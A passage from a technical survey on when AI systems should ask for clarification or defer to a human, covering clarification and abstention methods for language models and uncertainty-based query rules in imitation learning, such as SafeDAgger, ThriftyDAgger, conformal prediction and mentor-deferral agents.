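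Tang and colleagues take the opposite view, that ambiguity should depend on the model's knowledge. In their method, CircleClar, the model lists possible answers and writes a specific question for each. It then answers each question several times, and the method keeps a listed answer only if the model reliably gives it again. The model should abstain if no answers remain, give the answer if one remains, and ask the user which they meant if two or more remain. In most of their tests, this rule chose between the three responses better than models that picked one directly. The method's advantage in finding the right set of answers was smaller for stronger models, which could already list most of the alternatives.

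The rule can fail when a model knows that there are two films but knows the cast of only one. CircleClar drops the other film because the model can't answer for it, so a user who meant that film gets the wrong actor. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores readings that a model can recognize but not answer. It would be safer for the model to ask the user whenever the readings could lead to different answers, and then check whether it knows the answer for the film the user picked. If it doesn't, it still has to look up the answer or ask someone who knows.

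Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, used a simpler method in which they showed a model ten of its own sampled answers and told it to answer, ask the user for clarification or abstain. Without this help, six models asked or abstained on only 3% of 1,832 questions, more than half of which were ambiguous. With the best prompt for each model, accuracy on answered questions rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points. Much of this gain came because the models, especially the Qwen models, declined questions they would have got wrong.

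Clarification lowered the entropy of the answers by 54% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but by only 1.7% for the smaller OLMo 3 7B, which often lacked the facts to use the extra detail. The size of the drop helps distinguish missing context from missing knowledge, because answers should converge once the user supplies the missing context but will stay scattered if the model lacks the knowledge.

Telling the two apart before asking was much harder. Between 54% and 77% of the questions that the models selected for clarification were ambiguous, depending on the model and prompt, compared with 58.5% of all questions. Some models also explained their own conflicting guesses with ambiguities that weren't there, such as film adaptations that don't exist, and a user can't answer a clarifying question based on these.

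### Noticing a gap and asking about it

The most encouraging detection result comes from medicine. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple linear classifier on the internal activity of four language models to tell vague medical questions from clear ones. It scored between 0.89 and 1.00, where 0.5 is chance, and added almost no computing time. Replacing the flagged questions with clear versions raised accuracy by an average of 9.5 percentage points.

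Both figures probably overstate how well the method works. GPT-4o wrote the vague questions by rewriting clear ones, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognize GPT-4o's style. The accuracy test contained only vague questions, so a system that always asked for clarification would also have received the clear version of every question. Real patients may not know the missing detail, which the simulated patients always supplied.

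Even a model that can recognize ambiguity may not act on it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply asked to answer, they requested clarification at most about 5% of the time, and even less often when also given relevant Wikipedia passages. These figures overstate the gap between recognizing ambiguity and acting on it, because most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous.

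In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details such as the time period or the exact technical term from questions for three AI research agents, which search the web and write long reports. The agents usually didn't detect the omission, and when they did, they mostly stated an assumption and continued. Their reports fitted the original questions less well, but the citations supported the claims about as often as before, so the user may not notice what went wrong. Wen and colleagues conclude that agents need to separate what they can find by searching from what only the user can tell them.

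Newer models ask more often. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who leave some of their requirements unsaid. On information tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while every other model asked in 5% or fewer. But only 24% of the models' 609 questions were about something the user had left out. Another 53% were about requirements the user had already stated, and the rest had nothing to do with any requirement. Even when agents asked about a missing requirement on information tasks, they went on to meet it in only 10 of 33 cases, partly because the simulated users limited how much a question could reveal.

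## Setting thresholds and query probabilities in practice

Even with a score that separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, designers have to choose a rule for when the imitator asks. They can set a threshold above which it always asks and below which it acts alone, or they can make the probability of asking rise with the score.

The earlier imitator, which gives equal weight to a 70/30 policy and a 30/70 policy, has a mutual information of 0.119 bits, so with a cut-off of 0.2 bits it never asks. It draws its actions from the 50/50 average. If the person chooses A 70% of the time, the imitator chooses B 1.67 times as often as it should, and this never improves because it gets no answers.

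With a cut-off of 0.1 bits, the imitator still chooses B too often. It asks until one answer leads by two, which takes 3.4 questions on average. The mutual information then falls to 0.063 bits, and the imitator stops asking. If A is ahead, the forecast is 64% A and 36% B, so B happens 1.2 times as often as it should. In the other 16% of cases, B is ahead and happens 2.1 times as often as it should, and this error is permanent because the imitator no longer asks.

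Under the leftover-probability rule, the imitator takes B without asking 30% of the time and asks 40% of the time, so B happens 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 42% of the time, or 1.4 times as often as it should. On the first morning that is only a modest improvement, but the imitator keeps asking. With an α of 0.005, it takes about 44 mornings to collect the 17 or so answers it needs to rule out a candidate, and the wrong candidate survives only one time in 378.

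Grading the probability of asking is enough to produce the first morning's result, since an imitator that asked 40% of the time and otherwise drew from its average would also produce B 42% of the time. Taking the minimum over the candidates also protects against actions that the person never takes.

Graded rules have the practical disadvantage of scattering the questions. An imitator that asks with probability 40% at each of 100 decisions makes about 40 queries in 24 separate spells, and the person has to stop other work for each spell.

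### Cut-offs from training scores and predicted errors

The easiest way to set a cut-off is to compute the score for every training case and pick a quantile level, as Lee and colleagues do with the diffusion loss. At a level of 0.99, an imitator that makes 300 routine decisions a day would ask about three times a day, however much it had learned. Because a quantile depends only on how the scores rank, not on their size, an imitator with two demonstrations per fork and one with two thousand would both flag the top 1% of their own scores, although the first has far more epistemic uncertainty everywhere.

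Zhang and Cho (2016) present SafeDAgger in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. The method trains a second network to predict from the camera image whether the squared difference between the imitator's steering and the expert's would exceed 0.0025, which is a difference of 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. If the network predicts a larger error, the expert drives. Zhang and Cho chose this threshold so that about 20% of the initial examples would count as unsafe.

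In a racing simulator, a car trained only on demonstrations drove perfectly with this safeguard. The expert drove 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% of the time in traffic, and these shares fell with further training. The expert was a program that knew the exact positions and speeds of the other cars, while the imitator had only the image. Some of the imitator's errors therefore came from information it lacked, and asking the expert was the right response to those too.

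SafeDAgger learns from the expert's actions, so it can catch a mistake that an ensemble misses. The policy that steers straight at the obstacle has a squared error of 1 whichever side the person takes, so the second network learns to flag the obstacle, which prevents the collision. But the questions don't help the policy improve, because steering straight still gives the lowest average squared error.

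The opposite problem occurs when the policy always goes right but the person goes left 30% of the time. A large error is then less likely than not, so the network doesn't flag the obstacle and the imitator never goes left. The predicted error doesn't distinguish between a habit the imitator hasn't learned yet and variation in the person's behavior.

### Separate values for starting and stopping

If a score hovers around a single cut-off, control passes back and forth. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measure the resulting burden as

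$$\text{burden} \;=\; L \times \text{number of switches} \;+\; \text{number of human actions}$$

where $L$ is the time one switch takes, counted in actions. Ten interventions of two actions each involve 20 switches and take $20L + 20$ units of time. Two interventions of ten actions each take $4L + 20$. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the totals are 120 and 40.

LazyDAgger starts an intervention as SafeDAgger does, but ends it only when the difference between the human's action and the robot's proposal falls below a second, lower threshold. The robot can measure this difference instead of predicting it, because the human is already acting. In three simulated walking and running tasks, this reduced switches by 79%, 56% and 46%. When a real robot had to smooth, align and fold a cloth, LazyDAgger succeeded in 8 of 10 trials and SafeDAgger in 2. LazyDAgger needed 21 switches instead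 of 53, though the human performed 43 actions instead of 34.

Designers have to find both values by trial and error. Hoque and colleagues note that each change means rerunning the experiment, which uses human time that the method is supposed to save.

They also assume that the human always acts the same way in the same situation. Suppose a person's steering varies around the intended course with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the robot gets control back only when its action differs from the person's by less than 0.03. Even a robot that predicts the intended course perfectly will meet that threshold only about one time in four. The threshold therefore has to allow for the person's ordinary variation, or the person will keep driving on bends that the robot has already learned.

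### Starting from the time people have

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) argue in *ThriftyDAgger* that the size of an error is a poor guide to risk, because a large error is harmless while a gripper moves through empty space and a small one can ruin a grasp. Their robot asks for help when the situation is unfamiliar, as measured by ensemble disagreement, or when a learned estimate of the chance of failure is high. Designers set the two cut-offs by choosing the share of steps on which they want an intervention to start. For a target of 1%, each cut-off is set so that 99% of the situations the robot has visited fall below it.

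If two triggers are each set to fire on 1% of steps, the robot can hand control to the human on up to 2% of steps. When ThriftyDAgger was tested on a simulated task of putting a ring over a peg, unfamiliar situations caused a switch on 1.15% of steps and risky ones on 0.79%, almost twice the target in total. The trained robot succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 48 for LazyDAgger, 24 for SafeDAgger, and 57 for a robot trained by a person who decided when to step in. However, ThriftyDAgger's interventions were longer, and the human took about 44 actions per training episode, compared with 13 for LazyDAgger.

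Ten people then each looked after three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. The table gives the averages for sessions of 350 steps.

| Who decides when to intervene | Interventions | Tasks completed by the robots | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |
| The person, who watches all three robots | 10.6 | 5.1 | no game |

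Planning around people's time clearly helps, but a target rate reflects the supervisor's availability rather than the robot's uncertainty. Hoque and colleagues suggest a lower target at night, when fewer operators are available. The robot would be just as uncertain then as during the day, so it would need a safe alternative to asking, such as waiting until morning.

### Cut-offs with a guaranteed error rate

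Conformal prediction derives the cut-off from the error rate that the designers will accept. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, apply it to a robot whose language model proposes several next steps and gives each a probability. Their method, KnowNo, works as follows:

1. The designers collect $N$ example situations and label the correct step in each.
2. Each example gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct step.
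3. If $r$ is the accepted error rate, the cut-off $c$ is the score in place $\lceil (N+1)(1-r)\rceil$, counting from the smallest.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least $1-c$. It acts if exactly one remains and otherwise asks the human to choose.

With 400 examples and an error rate of 15%, $c$ is the 341st smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 30%.

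The coverage, which is the probability that the set of options contains the correct one, is then at least $1-r$. If the human always chooses correctly from the set, the robot succeeds at least that often. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong, as long as new situations come from the same source as the examples. Ren and colleagues also make the cut-off slightly stricter, so that the guarantee holds with 99% confidence for the particular examples they collected.

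A robot arm sorted food according to a person's partly unstated preferences, with a target of completing 75% of trials. It completed 74%, compared with 38% without help, and asked on 58% of steps. A simpler rule, which added up the model's probabilities until they reached a chosen total, did about as well but asked on 72% of steps. In a kitchen task, replacing the language model with GPT-3.5, a worse model that favored certain answer letters, raised the share of cases with a question from 67% to 86%, but the planned steps were still right about 87% of the time.

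Conformal methods can also adjust during use. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, place an interval around the robot's proposed action and ask when the interval is wide. After each human action, the method updates the margin $c$ on each side:

$$c_{\text{next}} \;=\; c + \frac{g}{p}\,(\text{miss} - r)$$

Here "miss" is 1 if the human's action fell outside the margin and 0 otherwise, $g$ sets the size of the adjustment, and $p$ is the probability that the robot sees the human's action at that step. With an $r$ of 10%, one miss widens the margin as much as nine hits narrow it. Dividing by $p$ makes up for the steps on which the human did nothing, so if the robot sees one action in five, each adjustment is five times as large.

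Zhao and colleagues prove that the long-run share of misses approaches $r$. They state the bound for every run, but it can hold only on average over runs, because if the robot happened never to see a human action, the margin would never change, however many actions it would have missed.

Calibration sets the width of the interval, but the threshold width at which the robot asks for help has to be chosen separately. Zhao and colleagues tuned this threshold by hand so that the robot would ask a few questions at the start. When they lowered it from 0.06 to 0.03, the human had to act on 70% to 80% of steps in the first episode, before anything had changed.

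### The conformal rule and a random human

The rule for sets of options can be tested on four kinds of fork. Suppose the examples for each row of the table come from many forks of that kind, and the designers want 90% coverage.

| Person at the fork | Forecast | Options kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a fair coin, and the imitator knows it | 50/50 | both | Always asks |
| Has a fixed road, unknown to the imitator | 50/50 | both | Asks |
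| Goes left 95% of the time, and the imitator knows it | 95/5 | left | Never asks and never goes right |
| Has a fixed road, which is left at 95% of forks | 95/5 | left | Never asks and is always wrong at 5% of forks |

In the first two rows, every example scores 0.5, so the robot keeps any option with a probability of at least 50%, which means both roads. In the last two rows, 95% of the examples score 0.05 and the rest score 0.95. The 90th percentile is therefore 0.05, so the robot keeps only options with a probability of at least 95%.

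Coverage is at least 90% in every row, so the guarantee holds. But the rule treats the first two people identically, although the robot needs to ask only the second. It also treats the last two identically, although the third person's occasional right turns are harmless variation that the robot should reproduce, while in the fourth row the robot is truly ignorant. Raising the coverage to 96% causes a different mistake. With enough examples, the cut-off jumps to 0.95 and the robot keeps both roads in both rows, so it asks every time.

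Zhao and colleagues' interval behaves the same way. If the robot plans to pass the obstacle on the right and the person goes left half the time, the margin must grow until it includes the left side, and the robot keeps asking. If the person goes left 5% of the time, the miss rate is below 10%, so the margin stays small.

Another problem is that coverage is an average over situations. A robot that is confidently wrong at 5 forks in 100 and right at the rest meets a 90% target without asking at any of the five, even if one of them leads to the weak bridge.

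Ren and colleagues also describe a version for tasks with several acceptable options, which requires only that the set contain at least one of them. This suits a robot asked to fetch any soda, but an imitator also has to match how often the person chooses each option.

### Deferring in proportion to what the mentor would teach

Before the imitator with the top set, Cohen and others had designed reward-seeking agents that sometimes hand control to a human mentor. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) describes BoMAI, whose mentor controls some entire episodes. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) describes Mentee, whose probability of deferring depends on the expected information gain.

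Mentee starts with prior weights for the mentor's possible policies and calculates how much it expects to learn if the mentor acts for the next $m$ steps. It considers several steps because an uninformative action may lead to a situation where the mentor's next action is informative. It also counts what it would learn about the environment, so it may defer to a mentor whose policy it can already predict. An imitator needs to count only what it would learn about the mentor's policy.

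For a single step, that part is the mutual information $I$. The simplest rule of this kind multiplies it by a constant η and stops at 1:

$$q \;=\; \min(1,\ \eta I)$$

If the imitator knows that person R tosses a fair coin, $I$ is 0 and it never defers. If it is unsure how R behaves, it defers until the answers no longer distinguish its candidates. The queries have to fade because the imitator can't learn more than there is to learn. Let $H$ be the entropy of the prior weights. Averaged over the candidates by those weights, the total information from all queries is at most $H$. At each step, the imitator asks with probability $q$ and then expects to gain $I$ bits, and $I$ is at least $q/\eta$. Therefore

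$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t q_t^2\right] \;\le\; \eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t q_t I_t\right] \;\le\; \eta H$$

If the true policy has prior weight $w$, the squared query probabilities add up to at most $\eta H/w$ on average. With three equally weighted candidates and $\eta = 1$, this limit is 4.75. The limit doesn't depend on the mentor's randomness.

The entropy limit doesn't cover an imitator that considers every probability of A between 0 and 1, because $H$ is then infinite. Its queries still become rarer, because $I$ is about $0.72/n$ bits after $n$ answers. With an η of 1, it makes about 120 queries in the first 10,000 steps and about 1,200 in the first million. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) also uses an information-based schedule, and proves that its agent relies on its mentor with diminishing probability while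 learning to earn at least as much reward as the mentor.

This rule handles a confident minority better than a cut-off does, but still poorly. With η = 1, the imitator that is 99% sure that D goes left asks with probability 8% each morning. If D avoids the left road, that imitator drives over the weak bridge about 11 times on average before it first asks.

With an η of 13, the imitator would ask on the first morning. But if the dissenting candidate had a weight of one in a million, η would have to be about 47,000 for the same result, and the imitator would then constantly ask about differences that hardly matter, as it would with a very low cut-off.

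### When the data grow

Epistemic uncertainty scores fall as data accumulate, so a fixed cut-off leads to fewer questions over time. The same is true of a fixed α. This works only if the scale of the score stays the same, and retraining a network can change it. Lee and colleagues therefore recompute their cut-off from the training data after every update.

In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) set the cut-off at a percentile of the most recent scores. They argue that fixed cut-offs are impractical because one that is too high suppresses useful advice early in training, and one that is too low makes the learner dependent on the expert. But with a percentile, a falling query rate can no longer serve as a sign that learning has succeeded, because the learner would ask as often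 as before even if every score fell to a hundredth of its former value.

Two other rules limit the learner's questions. After the learner asks, the expert drives for a few steps, and the learner then can't ask again for a few more. A budget also caps the share of training during which advice is available. At simulated junctions with fairly dense traffic, a learner without advice succeeded 67% of the time. With a 50% budget it succeeded 74% of the time, but with a 75% budget it succeeded only 64% of the time, which is worse than with no advice.

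In one driving study, the learner asked the expert for help when either epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty was high. Aleatoric uncertainty here meant unpredictable outcomes, such as those at a junction with a blocked view, and not variation in the expert's choices. The expert was a program that knew where every car was, so it could answer questions that the learner could not have resolved with more training. When no expert was available, the car could brake if aleatoric uncertainty was high, which raised success to 76%. High aleatoric uncertainty can therefore justify caution even when asking an expert would not help.

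A designer can adjust the threshold after each retraining without fixing the number of questions. One way is to set aside some forks that the imitator has learned and some that it has never seen, then place the threshold between the two groups' uncertainty scores. The imitator then stops asking routine questions as it learns, but still asks when it meets a new fork.

### When the person changes

An imitator that has stopped asking won't detect a change in the demonstrator's habits. Suppose the demonstrator has always taken the left road, but a bridge on it weakens and the demonstrator would now go right. All the remaining candidate models still predict left, so the imitator keeps crossing the bridge without asking and gets no evidence that the demonstrator would now go right.

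In theory, the top-set rule covers this case, because "left until 1 June, then right" can be one of the candidates. But suppose the prior gives D a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing each morning. With an α of 0.0001, the candidate that predicts a change today is always in the top set, so the imitator asks every day until D changes, whereas with an α of 0.01 that candidate is never included and the imitator never asks.

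The alternative is a minimum query probability that applies even when the imitator is certain. Let $h$ be the chance that the person changes on a given morning, and let a wrong turn cost $c$ times as much as a query. If the imitator asks with probability $f$, it makes $(1-f)/f$ wrong turns on average before it discovers a change, so the daily cost is about

$$f \;+\; h\,c\,\frac{1-f}{f}$$

This is lowest when $f=\sqrt{hc}$, as long as that is at most 1. If $h$ is 1 in 1,000 and a wrong turn is as bad as ten queries, the imitator should ask on about one morning in ten. If a wrong turn is as bad as a thousand queries, it should ask every morning.

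The experiments of Zhao and colleagues depend on such a minimum. In their simulation, a robot learned to carry a cup to one place, and in a later episode the expert wanted it somewhere else. The robot first received evidence of the change because the expert stepped in, unasked, on 20% of steps. With the conformal method, the robot's margins then widened, and the share of steps with human help rose from about 20% to about 60% in that episode. With an ensemble-based method, the share stayed near 30% because the networks all still predicted the old place. When the expert's goal moved in three smaller shifts, the two methods asked about equally often after the first and last, and the conformal method asked more after the second.

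Their simulated robot also used a graded rule, with $u$ for the width of the interval:

$$q \;=\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-100\,(u-0.06)}}$$

The learner asks 5% of the time at a width of 0.03, half the time at 0.06 and 98% of the time at 0.10. Even at a width of 0 it asks about once in 400 steps, so it would eventually detect a change even if the expert never interrupted. Zhao and colleagues used a hard cut-off on a real robot that wiped a whiteboard, so below the cut-off all new evidence came from the random interventions.

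Once the imitator detects a change, its old data slow its adjustment. Suppose a person chose A two times in three for 300 answers and then switches to one time in three. A's lead is about 100, and each new answer reduces it by a third on average, so the imitator needs about 300 more answers before the two policies are level again. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by keeping only the latest 300 examples in the simulation.

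Designers have to choose the cut-off and the length of the imitator's memory together. An imitator that considers every probability of A and remembers only the last 30 answers can't get its mutual information much below 0.72/30, or 0.024 bits. With a cut-off of 0.02 bits, it would keep asking forever, even if the person never changed again.
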